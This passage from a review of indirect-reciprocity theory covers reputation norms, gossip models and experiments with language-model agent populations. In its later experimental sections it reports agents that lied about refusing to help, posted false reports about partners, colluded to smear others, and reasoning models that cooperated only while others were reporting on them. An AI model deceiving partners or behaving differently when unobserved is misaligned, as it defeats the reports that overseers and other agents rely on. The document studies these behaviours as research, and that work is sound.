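In 12 of the groups, players could also see how their recipient's own earlier recipients had behaved, but this had no obvious effect. Milinski thinks this may be because everyone had watched all the earlier rounds anyway, so the result is little evidence of what people would do with information they didn't already have.

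Later experiments gave more mixed results, according to the review *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026). Ule and colleagues let players buy information about the people the recipient had helped or refused. Among players who helped selectively, about twice as many relied only on the recipient's own acts as used both kinds of information. Swakman and colleagues also charged for the additional information, but found that players used it when the recipient had refused someone, and were more willing to help if the person refused had been bad. Bolton and colleagues found that players helped most when they had both kinds of information.

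Questionnaires suggest that people withhold judgment of someone who refuses to help a person with a bad reputation. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports three experiments with 200 people each. In one, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. The worker was described either as reliable and always ready to cover for others, or as someone who often takes time off for selfish reasons. Participants approved of a colleague who agreed to help either worker and disapproved of one who refused the reliable worker. When the colleague refused the unreliable worker, the ratings clustered in the middle of the scale. If some participants had used image scoring and others simple standing, the ratings would have formed two separate peaks, one good and one bad.

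A neutral verdict could mean that the donor's reputation becomes neutral or that it doesn't change. To distinguish the two, Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, also varied the donor's earlier reputation (good, neutral or bad). Helping raised it one step and refusing lowered it one step, except that refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged. This is close to the leading-eight norm called standing, with a third level of reputation added. People's judgments may therefore fit the theory better than the 2001 experiment suggested.

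The 2025 paper also tests whether cooperation would survive under this way of judging. In the simulation, b = 3 and c = 1, help occasionally failed, and a small number of newcomers with random strategies kept arriving. Defectors spread at first, but the population later settled on helping everyone with a good or neutral reputation, and nearly every encounter ended in help.

People who judge a refusal fairly may not act on that judgment. Tateishi and Imada asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors from 0 to 100, and donors who had refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than those who had refused a bad one. Yet the same people said they would be more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for this. No money depended on the answers, so the result may not hold when money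 is at stake. If it did, it would undermine the norm, because a discriminator's income depends on what others give it, not on how highly they rate it.

Simple scoring also works in some markets. Sigmund points out that eBay maintained a remarkably high level of honesty with customer ratings that ignored the customers' own reputations. The main flaw in image scoring matters less there because the ratings come from people who have completed a deal, so someone who declines to buy from a dishonest seller gets no bad mark. A reputation system for AI agents could likewise record only how agents behaved in deals they had accepted. This wouldn't work for favours, such as answering a stranger's request, because the system would need to judge refusals too.

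Milinski suggests people might prefer image scoring because it requires less memory and tolerates missing information better than standing does. To judge a refusal by standing, an observer must know whether the recipient was in good standing, which may depend on whether the recipient's own last refusal was justified, and so on. One missing piece of this history can make the judgment impossible. With image scoring, a player who has helped fifteen times more often than it has refused still looks good even if a few encounters are missing.

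Software could avoid most of this work by determining each agent's standing at the time of each encounter and storing it in a shared register, so nobody would have to trace the chain again. But everyone would have to accept the same register, and stern judging in particular breaks down when observers disagree even slightly about who is good.

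## Private opinions and gossip

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed in their search that everyone learns of each act and judges it the same way. Agents that keep their own records will sometimes disagree, because each one sees different encounters and sometimes misreads them. Theorists call this private assessment, and most of the leading eight do badly under it.

### How one mistake spreads

Suppose, for example, that four agents, A, B, C and D, all judge by simple standing and think well of each other. C helps someone, but A misreads the log and records a refusal. A now thinks C is bad, while B and D still think C is good.

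When C asks A for help, A refuses, as the norm requires. B sees A refuse a good agent for no apparent reason and decides A is bad. D misses this encounter and still thinks well of A, so when B later refuses A, D decides B is bad too. A made the only mistake, but B lost D's good opinion by following the norm correctly.

How far bad opinions spread depends on the norm. Suppose that in each round every agent forms a new opinion of every other agent by watching it deal with one random recipient, and that a share x of all opinions is bad. Under stern judging, an observer approves of a donor only if both have the same opinion of the recipient. Their opinions differ with probability 2x(1 − x), which is then the share of bad opinions in the next round. While x is small, this is almost 2x, so bad opinions nearly double every round. If 1 percent are bad at the start, about 24 percent are bad after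 five rounds, and the share eventually settles at 50 percent.

Under simple standing, an observer disapproves only if the donor thought the recipient bad and the observer thought it good. That happens with probability x(1 − x), slightly less than x, so disagreement slowly fades unless new mistakes keep adding to it. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* compares how fast the leading eight recover from a single disagreement. Recovery speed depends mainly on how observers judge a good player who helps a bad one, a case that stern judging and simple standing treat differently.

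When half of all opinions are bad regardless of how anyone behaves, a reputation carries no information. Defectors then receive as much help as discriminators, but only discriminators lower their own payoff by helping. No benefit from being helped, however large, can offset that loss, so stern judging without communication always ends in defection.

### The leading eight without a shared opinion

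Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested the leading eight norms under these conditions. Most failed to evolve, and those that did could not sustain full cooperation. Cooperation fell considerably when errors were common.

Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, reran this baseline with 50 players, b = 5 and c = 1. Each bystander had a 90 percent chance of seeing an encounter and a 5 percent chance of misreading it. Each of the eight norms competed separately with unconditional helpers and defectors, and players tended to copy those who earned more. Only consistent standing prevailed more than half of the time. Staying prevailed 24 percent of the time. L1, which resembles simple standing but doesn't let bad players clear their records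 by refusing each other, prevailed 30 percent of the time. Cooperation did not evolve with the other five norms. Changing the error rate, the benefit or the chance of observation didn't alter the general pattern.

Other strategies can displace the better norms, as happened with L1. In a population with equal numbers of L1 players, unconditional helpers and defectors, the L1 players thought badly of each other 11.6 percent of the time, more than twice the error rate. They therefore refused to help each other too often. This allowed unconditional helpers to spread among them, which led to the same kind of cycle as under image scoring. Defectors dominated 66 percent of the time.

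Simple standing and stern judging were among the five norms that failed completely. Four of the five let bad players regain a good reputation by refusing to help each other. Defectors refuse everybody, so under these norms about half of them look good at any moment. The first discriminators to arrive would waste their help on that half, which probably explains why these norms never spread.

The fifth, judging, is the strictest of the eight. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, note that it splits a population with private opinions into many hostile groups and produces the least cooperation of any. They find one advantage, that it heavily penalises players who often misjudge others. Most models give every player the same error rate and so can't show this effect.

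Researchers disagree about how much private assessment undermines the stability of moral rules. In *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, Perret, Krellner and Han (2021) searched all possible moral rules under private assessment and found many that were evolutionarily stable without errors, but none that remained stable with them. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) found that simple standing can be stable under private and noisy assessment, although stern judging can't. This is consistent with simple standing's failure in the simulations, since a norm that can resist invaders once everyone uses it may still be unable to spread among defectors.

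Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017) found in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* that discriminators and unconditional helpers can also coexist stably when opinions are private. The simulations with 50 players could not produce this mixture, because each newcomer's norm either took over or died out before the next newcomer appeared.

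### How much gossip is enough

The players in these models never talk to each other. Hilbe's team already had some numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation, according to *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018). Theorists had long assumed that gossip would make opinions agree, but they hadn't worked out how much gossip a population would need.

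*A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) describes a model in which each player first judges every other player privately, after watching that player deal with one random recipient. The players then gossip for a period, and the two steps repeat until reputations settle. Players compare earnings and copy more successful strategies only after reputations have settled.

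The gossip takes one of two forms. In the first, every player picks a random peer in each of T rounds and adopts that peer's opinion of the person under discussion. In the second, one randomly chosen player is the source, and each of the others adopts the source's opinion with probability Q and otherwise keeps their own.

These turn out to be mathematically equivalent. Neither form changes the average opinion of a player, but both make it more likely that two people's opinions come from the same original judgment. With a single source, this happens when both have consulted it, which has probability Q². With random peers in a population of N, two players happen to copy the same person with probability 1/N in each round. After T rounds, the chance that their opinions still have separate origins is about e^(−T/N). Both forms therefore leave the same amount of disagreement when

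e^(−T/N) = 1 − Q²

In a population of 100, one round of peer gossip has the same effect as a 10 percent chance of consulting the source, and 100 rounds have the same effect as an 80 percent chance.

Kawakatsu and colleagues then derived the minimum amount of gossip that makes cooperation stable under stern judging. Let k be b/c, let a be the probability of a wrong judgment, and let m be the probability that an attempt to help fails. If everyone shared one opinion, k would have to exceed k₀ = 1/[(1 − m)(1 − 2a)], the threshold that Glynatsi and colleagues give when no refusals pass for help. With private opinions and gossip, there is a second condition:

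T/N > ln{[2 − k/(k − 1/(2 − 2a))] × k/(k − k₀)}

In the main example, k is 5 and both error rates are 2 percent. Without gossip, defectors take over from any starting point. With T/N at 0.4, or 40 rounds among 100 players, a wide range of starting mixtures leads to a population of discriminators, in which about 70 percent of opinions are good. The minimum T/N given by the formula is about 0.12, which is 12 rounds, or a one-in-three chance of consulting a single source.

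The amount needed rises as the benefit shrinks, and it also depends on the norm. The table includes shunning, which isn't one of the leading eight. Under shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad whether they help or refuse. The percentages are the values of Q above which discriminators can hold off defectors, with both error rates at 2 percent:

| b/c | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
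|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 63% | 83% |
| 2 | 0 | 54% | 72% |
| 3 | 0 | 43% | 58% |
| 5 | 0 | 33% | 44% |

Simple standing needs no gossip in any of these cases. With b/c = 3 and wholly private opinions, discriminators get help from about 83 percent of donors and a lone defector from about 18 percent. Unconditional helpers do slightly better than discriminators and can spread, but the model settles on a mixture of the two, much as Okada and colleagues found. Stern judging is more sensitive to mistakes. If both error rates rise from 2 to 10 percent, its figure for b/c = 3 rises from 43 to 55 percent.

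In the special case of image scoring, gossip makes no difference to stability, because observers ignore the recipient's reputation and so can't disagree about whether a refusal was justified.

The two forms of gossip may have the same effect, but peer gossip takes far more communication. At b/c = 3 under stern judging, 100 agents would need 21 rounds of peer gossip between rounds of observation. Ten thousand agents would need about 2,080, and in each of those rounds every agent would have to copy an opinion about every other agent. With a single source, 43 percent of agents would look up each reputation once, whatever the size of the population. Kawakatsu and colleagues point out that in an infinitely large population, no finite amount of peer gossip would increase agreement.

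Agents that asked several peers and followed the majority might agree much sooner than agents that copy at random. The model doesn't cover this, or networks in which agents gossip only within their own circle and so might form camps with opposite opinions of the same player.

### When gossip is wrong

Kawakatsu and colleagues also drop the assumption that everyone passes on opinions accurately, and let a good opinion sometimes arrive as a bad one or the reverse. If both errors are equally likely, the population has to gossip for longer. Even unlimited gossip then doesn't bring everyone to the same opinion, and cooperation needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost.

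The effect of noise depends on the error rate per message multiplied by population size. The noise levels studied correspond to combined error rates of 0.5 to 3.5 percent among 100 players, but only 0.005 to 0.035 percent among 10,000. Peer gossip in a large population would therefore have to be far more accurate, as well as far longer.

Slanted gossip can help cooperation. If most errors in gossip turn bad opinions into good ones, cooperation needs less gossip under all the norms examined, because players come to agree that most people are good.

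Errors that slant opinions towards bad usually make cooperation harder to sustain. Under stern judging with very noisy messages, a mild slant has this effect, but a strong one makes cooperation easier to sustain. Opinions that nearly always change in the same direction bring people into agreement, and under stern judging donors gain a good reputation by refusing recipients that everyone considers bad. Under simple standing and shunning, even a strong slant towards bad opinions makes cooperation harder.

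These results assume that everybody slants their gossip in the same way. They might be quite different if a group praised its own members and criticized outsiders. Deliberate lying is a separate problem, because in some earlier models liars can do better than honest gossips.

### Forgiveness, finer scores and other remedies

If players think badly of each other too often, the obvious remedy is to make them more forgiving. Schmid and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. Players could be generous in judging, by sometimes assigning a good reputation when the norm prescribed a bad one, or generous in acting, by sometimes helping a recipient when the norm prescribed refusal.

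Generosity in judging made things worse. With 5 percent misreadings, adding 5 percent generosity raised how often L1 players thought badly of each other from 11.6 to 12.5 percent of the time, and how often they thought well of defectors from 7.5 to 13.9 percent. When strategies could spread, the defectors' share rose from 66 to 79 percent.

A private pardon has the same effect as a private mistake, because an observer who quietly forgives C then expects others to help C and condemns those who don't. Generous help, by contrast, is visible to others. It reduced the L1 players' bad opinions of each other to 10.9 percent, but it also gave some help to defectors, whose share still rose slightly, to 67 percent. Staying was the only norm that gained from it, with its share growing from 24 to 27 percent. Forgiveness works better with image scoring because a helper always looks good, whereas under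 many of the leading eight an agent that helps the wrong recipient can lose its own reputation.

Finer scores look more promising. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) replaced good and bad with a range of scores. Players help anyone whose score is above a threshold. This corrects errors, and four norms remained stable even though information was private and unreliable. For instance, an agent three points above the threshold can still receive help after a misreading that would have marked it as bad on a two-step scale. But it can also refuse to help a few times and still receive help, so a long scale would give an agent with a good history more room to exploit that history.

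Observers might also allow for error when they judge. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, modelled players who know how common mistakes are and how many people are good, and who use both to work out whether a donor meant well. This reasoning reduced cooperation under every norm they tried except image scoring. Optimism about other people generally reduced cooperation further, and pessimism sometimes helped. An AI agent that reasons carefully about its evidence won't necessarily make a reputation system work better.

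Observers can instead judge a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient. If A refused to help C because A thought C was bad, B accepts the refusal as justified even though B disagrees about C. Kawakatsu and colleagues show that this has the same mathematical effect as consulting a single source. At b/c = 3 under stern judging, observers would need to judge this way only about 19 percent of the time. AI agents could make this easy by attaching their record of the recipient to each refusal. But an agent that wanted to avoid helping could attach a false record, so the method works only if others can check when the record was made and what it was based on.

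### Gossip among people

People act on what they hear from others. In a 2007 experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues, players wrote short comments about each other and cooperated more with partners who had received positive comments. The comments swayed even players who could also see their partner's actual decisions, so someone could use gossip to mislead players who already had the facts.

In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) compared gossip with fines. Participants played four rounds of a game in which each could contribute to a common pot. Some could send notes about group members to those members' future partners, and some could pay to reduce another member's earnings by three times as much. The option to gossip raised both cooperation and earnings. The option to punish lowered earnings and had no overall effect on cooperation, though it raised cooperation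 in the last two rounds. Participants who could gossip were also more trusting and trustworthy in a later game.

The gossiper's motive seems to matter, however, as the title of *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* states. It isn't obvious why anyone gossips, since the listeners get most of the benefit. *Explaining the evolution of gossip* suggests, based on a simulation, that people treat gossipers better because they know their behaviour will be reported to others. An AI agent known to publish reports on its partners might get better treatment for the same reason.

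### One shared record or many private ones

Designers of a reputation system for AI agents could avoid most of this trouble by having every agent consult the same record. Kawakatsu and colleagues model a population of discriminators with error rates of 2 percent. About 96 percent of reputations are good when everyone shares them. With private opinions, the figure is 83 percent under simple standing and 50 percent under stern judging.

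But a mistake in a shared record reaches everyone. The 4 percent of agents with a bad mark would be unable to get help from any discriminator until they regained good standing. With private records under simple standing, an agent would lose about a sixth of its help but could still get help from the rest of the population. Anyone who wanted to ruin a rival's reputation or hide a refusal to help would also have to deceive many observers instead of one.

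Judging by the table, agents can compromise by taking some of their opinions from the shared record and forming the rest themselves. Under stern judging with b/c = 3, it is enough to take somewhat more than 43 percent from the record. Under simple standing, agents would probably need the record to establish cooperation but could do without it afterward.

The compromise would work less well if the shared record had a persistent fault. In the model, the source is a player chosen at random each period who is no less accurate than anyone else, so its mistakes don't last. A permanent register that misread the logs of one type of agent would keep marking those agents down. Agents that had kept their own records would be best placed to notice.

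## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

The players in the models described so far follow fixed rules. A language-model agent reads a description of its situation and decides what to do, so researchers have to run it to find out whether it takes reputations into account. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) did this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

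### Ten generations of donors

Each population consisted of 12 agents running on the same model. Each agent started with 10 units and played 12 rounds of a donation game in which the donor could give up any share of its units and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met twice. The donor could see what share the recipient had given in its last turn as a donor, what the receiver of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After the last round, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and replaced the agents that had been eliminated. This continued for ten generations, with five runs per model.

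On average, only the Claude populations became more cooperative. In the best run for each model, the share that agents gave away rose by about 4.4 percent per generation with Claude and 1.2 percent with Gemini, and fell by about 1.7 percent with GPT-4o.

Even with Claude, cooperation failed to develop in two of the five runs. In those two, the first generation gave away 44 and 47 percent on average, compared with 50, 53 and 54 percent in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation depends on a threshold of initial generosity. This would fit the theory of image scoring, in which discriminators must be common enough at the start to spread, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

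When donors could see only the recipient's own last donation, cooperation grew less with Claude and no longer grew with Gemini. The agents may have needed the longer history to tell justified refusals from unjustified ones, or they may just have used it to judge how generous the whole population was.

In another version, donors could give up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents used this option in 0.06 percent of encounters and ended up with more units than they did without it. Gemini agents used it in 14 percent and ended up with far fewer.

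This experiment includes selection, since the top earners pass on their strategies, but the new agents also changed the strategies they read. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so part of the trend may come from the models' own tendencies rather than from selection. Agents built on different models also never competed with each other. Claude populations grew richer than GPT-4o populations, but a few GPT-4o agents might have prospered among Claude agents by taking more than they gave.

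### Public gossip among self-interested agents

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tests agents under harder conditions. Its system, ALIGN, instructs each agent to care only about its own long-run payoff. No two agents meet twice, and only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. The recipient then posts a short public message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Every agent can read all earlier messages before it acts.

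The paper first analyzes when purely self-interested players would cooperate. If everyone knows that the game ends after round 36, the donor in that round refuses to donate, because a good reputation is worth nothing afterwards. The donor in round 35 therefore has no reason to protect its reputation either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even if everyone can see every act, refusing everyone is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no player could gain at any point by changing its own.

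In a game with no known end, refusal is still the only equilibrium if nobody hears what donors did. Public gossip changes this. Let γ be the weight that a player gives to a payoff one round later, compared with the same payoff now. If players take turns as donor and recipient and everyone helps, a donor can expect

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

A donor that refuses gets a bad report and can expect 0 from then on. Helping is therefore worthwhile if γ is at least c/b, which is one third in the running example. The condition resembles the one for direct reciprocity, except that third parties return the help instead of the recipient.

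The strategy in the proof has the same weakness as image scoring, however, because recipients report every refusal, including a refusal to help a known defector. The result still holds if refusing a bad recipient doesn't count against the donor, as under the standing rule. The proof also assumes that recipients report truthfully, but their payoff doesn't depend on what they report, so they gain nothing by either lying or telling the truth.

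Universal refusal is still an equilibrium when agents gossip, because a good reputation brings no benefit if no donor acts on the reports. The theory therefore can't predict whether language models will end up cooperating.

### Results by model

The experiment used nine agents, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99. There were 36 encounters, so each pair met once and each agent was a donor four times. In the open-ended version, the prompt said that rounds would continue indefinitely, although the researchers stopped after the same 36 encounters. The agents ran on four chat models, which answer straight away, or on four that the paper classes as reasoning models, which are meant to work through a problem before answering. Each figure is the percentage of encounters in which the donor helped, averaged over five runs:

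| Model | Type | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, no hints | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | chat | 0 | 94 | 98 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | chat | 36 | 99 | 100 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8 | 60 | 91 | 0 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | chat | 0 | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | reasoning | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 0 | 98 | 100 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2 | reasoning | 0 | 73 | 46 | 0 |
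| Qwen3-235B | reasoning | 0 | 69 | 69 | 0 |

The "no hints" column comes from a version of the open-ended game that omitted the main prompts' advice on how to check for an equilibrium.

Gossip raised cooperation for every model in the open-ended game. Gemini, Kimi and Qwen showed middling levels of cooperation in the main gossip condition, but their standard errors were 16 to 24 percentage points, so their ranking is unreliable.

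The researchers conclude that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them, whereas chat models often cooperate even against their own interest. GPT-4o mini is the clearest example of a chat model doing this, since it helped 96 percent of the time even when the last round was known. In a further test, the researchers lowered γ to 0.1, below the threshold of c/b = 0.2. The reasoning version of DeepSeek then never helped and o4-mini helped 1 percent of the time, while GPT-4o mini helped every time.

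Other results fit less well. Kimi, one of the reasoning models, still helped in 52 percent of encounters at γ = 0.1, and two of the four chat models never helped when the last round was known. DeepSeek-V3.1 allows the cleanest comparison because it ran in both reasoning and chat modes. In the donation game, the two versions differed clearly only at γ = 0.1, where the chat version helped 27 percent of the time. In an open-ended Prisoner's Dilemma with gossip, the reasoning version cooperated every time and the chat version 68 percent of the time. Reasoning probably makes agents more sensitive to incentives, but the differences between models are at least as large as this effect.

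All four reasoning models refused to cooperate every time when nobody would report on them. This result is relevant to what kind of agent a reputation system would select for. An operator could count on such agents to cooperate only while others kept reporting on them.

The team also tested a market with six sellers and six buyers, which is closer to what commercial agents might do. Sellers could save money by supplying low-quality products, and buyers could post reviews. With the reasoning version of DeepSeek, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11 to 99 percent, and buyers chose the more expensive customised product 95 percent of the time, up from 8 percent. With GPT-4o mini, the high-quality share rose only from 0 to 13 percent, and average earnings hardly changed.

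### Defectors, liars and boasters

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also reports tests with hostile agents. In one test, an agent always refused to help and never posted a message. The other agents helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. In another, two colluding agents refused everyone, praised each other and posted false criticism of the rest. With most of the models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders, partly because they compared the public reports with their own experience. A larger group of colluders might do better.

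Some agents posted false reports without being instructed to. One Gemini agent thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused, and one Qwen agent condemned a donor for refusing when the donor had just helped.

Cooperation fell more when donors could post their own accounts of their actions. The reasoning version of DeepSeek still always helped and always told the truth, and o4-mini came close. But cooperation fell from 94 to 15 percent with LLaMA, from 73 to 22 percent with Kimi, and from 69 percent to zero with Qwen. Many of these agents refused to help and then claimed they had. One Qwen agent reasoned that nobody had a track record in the first round, so others would be unsure whom to believe. Lying didn't benefit them in the long run, since recipients still posted their own reports and the liars' populations ended up poorer.

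The researchers also replaced the written messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. The o4-mini agents helped only 20 percent of the time when the prompt didn't define the digits, but 99 percent of the time when it defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning. Four of the eight models reached at least 99 percent with this code, so the theory's good and bad labels can be enough to sustain cooperation if all agents interpret them the same way. Written messages worked better for the other four models, though for some of them the difference could be due to chance.

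### Agents that choose their partners

The studies above matched agents at random. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let agents decide whom to deal with again. In their system, RepuNet, each agent writes a short assessment of every partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and updates it after each encounter or piece of gossip. The agent then decides whether to keep the connection.

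Twenty agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompts described ten of them as self-interested and ten as altruistic. GPT-4o mini agents cooperated 93 percent of the time in the last five rounds with RepuNet and 9 percent without it. Two other models gave similar results. Agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off those with bad ones.

Indirect reciprocity may have contributed little to this. Without gossip, agents still cooperated 90 percent of the time, so most of the effect came from direct experience and the freedom to drop a bad partner. With gossip but no assessments, cooperation was 46 percent and varied widely between runs. In a second scenario, about an energy-saving programme, around 90 percent of the gossip was positive, and agents that seldom pass on bad news would be poor at warning strangers about a defector.

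### How much depends on the prompt

Without a reputation system, GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate varied widely with the set-up. In Ren and colleagues' game without reputations, where half of the agents had altruistic descriptions, it cooperated 9 percent of the time in the last rounds. In the ALIGN version of the Prisoner's Dilemma without gossip, it cooperated 91 percent of the time, even though every agent had instructions to be self-interested. The payoffs and the number of rounds also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any one detail.

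Small changes to the ALIGN prompts also had large effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 60 percent of the time in the main gossip condition, 91 percent without the hints about equilibrium, and 98 percent when the agents no longer wrote reflections for later use. But Kimi and Qwen stopped helping altogether without those reflections. A company would therefore need to test its agents with the exact instructions they will be given when deployed.

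The prompts also supply much of what an experimenter might hope to see emerge. ALIGN donors read that the recipient will publish a permanent message about them, visible to all future agents. Donors that cooperate then explain, often in game-theory terms, that a good reputation will bring them help later. The models have probably read about these games in training. Vallinder and Hughes point out that one model's training data may cover a particular game far better than another's, and the ALIGN researchers accept that their agents bring human ideas about reputation and punishment. This might even help AI agents in the real world, since they would bring the same ideas there. But it also makes success in a textbook game weak evidence of how agents would behave in situations that textbooks don't cover.

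The populations had only 5 to 20 members, and in ALIGN every agent could read the entire log. This shared log resembles the single source in Kawakatsu and colleagues' model of gossip more than it resembles peer-to-peer gossip, so it avoids most of the problems with private opinions. For larger populations, the researchers suggest storing the log outside the prompt and retrieving only the messages about an agent's current partner. Each agent would then have less to read, but also less evidence of whether the agents who wrote those messages were reliable.

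### Language models as judges of conduct

A reputation system might also use language models to judge whether an act was good or bad. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 models to make such judgments. The researchers wrote 43,200 short cases in which one person helps or refuses another, varying the people's names, what was at stake and whether the recipient had a good or bad reputation.

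All the models except Llama 2 7B, an early and small one, generally approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient but were divided about refusing one, which puts these models between image scoring and simple standing. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

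Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 players who copied successful strategies while everyone's reputation followed one of these norms. With b/c = 5, error rates of 1 percent and shared reputations, players helped in about 96 percent of encounters under stern judging, 75 percent under simple standing, 51 percent under image scoring and 24 percent under shunning. Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts therefore produced the most cooperation of any model when reputations were shared, but almost none when each player held private opinions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose verdicts were close to image scoring, led to moderate cooperation in both cases. Which model to choose for judging conduct would thus depend on whether all agents use the same record.

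Some prompts tried to improve the verdicts by telling the model that its verdict might affect other people's choices and that its goal was to maximise cooperation. All the models tested this way moved towards image scoring, which helps when opinions are private but sustains much less cooperation than simple standing when opinions are shared. A designer would do better to specify the norm than to state only the goal.

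Nearly all the models also judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and the kind of help involved affected their judgments even more. If agents act under their operators' names, a model that judges this way could give two operators different reputations for the same conduct.

### Judging members of a group

Agents will often work in groups, where one act affects several others at once. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to this case. Each member can pay 1 into a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor R and divided equally among all members, whether they paid or not. With three members and R = 2, each gains 1 if everybody pays. If one doesn't pay, that member gains 1.33 and the others gain 0.33 each.

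Wei and colleagues searched all 262,144 combinations of judging rule and action rule for three players. With error rates of 2 percent, they found 656 that kept cooperation stable at R = 2, but only 128 at R = 1.1, where cooperation adds little. These 128 follow a principle summarized in the paper as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players cooperate when both others are good. When exactly one of the others is bad, a good player defects and keeps its good reputation. With two players, this principle reduces to the leading eight.

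A single bad member has to stop everyone from contributing because a defector is rare when it first appears, so the other members of its group are nearly always good. If they keep contributing, the defector earns more than they do and spreads. Groups with two bad members are so uncommon in a cooperative population that the rule for them hardly matters, and the 128 norms differ on that point.

Under 12 of the 128 norms, a population playing in groups can also get stuck with nearly everyone in bad standing, which doesn't happen in the two-player theory. If the share of good players falls below a tipping point, bad players almost never meet enough good ones to regain a good reputation. Wei and colleagues found that this happens only when observers wrongly assign bad reputations much more often than they wrongly assign good ones. In the case they examined most closely, the ratio had to exceed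 about 20 to 1.

They then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge acts in the three-player game, with 50 queries for each case. The prompts labelled the two acts X and Y so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not sway the verdicts. Given only the rules, both models approved of paying and disapproved of not paying almost regardless of who else was in the group, much as under image scoring. When the prompt described the common features of the leading eight, or stated that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riders, the models approved of not paying more often, mostly when both other members were bad. When exactly one was bad, they approved of it only in a minority of cases. In the theory, defectors could invade a population that relied on such forgiving judges.

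The models' reluctance is understandable, because a player who refuses to pay also hurts the good third member. The strict rule would also prevent more cooperation in larger groups. If 2 percent of players have a bad reputation, a player's fellow members are all good 96 percent of the time in a group of three, 83 percent in a group of ten, and 37 percent in a group of fifty.

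## What others must be able to observe

To apply a norm such as simple standing, observers must know that an encounter took place, what the agent did, and what reputation the other party had at the time. Without that reputation, they can't distinguish an agent that refused to help a known cheat from one that refused to help an honest partner. Real records will always have gaps, and some do much more harm than others.

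### Unseen acts and unknown reputations

*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) considers what happens when observers see only some of what donors do, and a donor's reputation stays the same when nobody sees the act. Missing these acts doesn't change the condition for stable cooperation. Suppose the benefit of receiving help is b = 3. If observers see every act, a good reputation is worth 3, because it lasts only until its holder's next turn as a donor. If they see half of all acts, it lasts twice as long on average and is worth 6, but a refusal destroys it only half the time, so the expected loss from refusing is still 3.

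This result holds only if players stay in the game for a long time. Suppose observers see one act in 20, and an agent will need help only six more times. Its reputation is worth at most 18, so the expected loss from a refusal is at most 0.9. That is less than the 1 it would give up by helping, so the agent does better by refusing. The result also assumes that acts go unseen at random, whereas a real agent might be able to tell when nobody is watching. Finally, everyone must share one opinion of each player. When opinions are private, fewer observers mean more disagreement, and if opinions become completely independent, no norm can keep cooperation stable in a population where everyone follows it.

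In the other kind of gap, neither the donor nor the observers can always find out the recipient's reputation. Donors help recipients they know nothing about, so a bad player whose reputation is unknown also gets help. If others know a player's reputation with probability q, a good reputation is worth only q × b, which must exceed c, as in image scoring. Punishment can lower this threshold. If donors could give up 0.5 to take 4 away from a recipient known to be bad, q would need to exceed only one seventh instead of one third. Kim and Murase compare this policy of helping strangers and punishing only those known to be bad to the presumption of innocence.

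*Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011) had already examined a harder case, in which the donor and the observer may know different things. Suppose A, the donor, refuses to help B because it knows that B is a defector. C, the observer, sees the refusal but knows nothing about B, and must decide whether to think worse of A.

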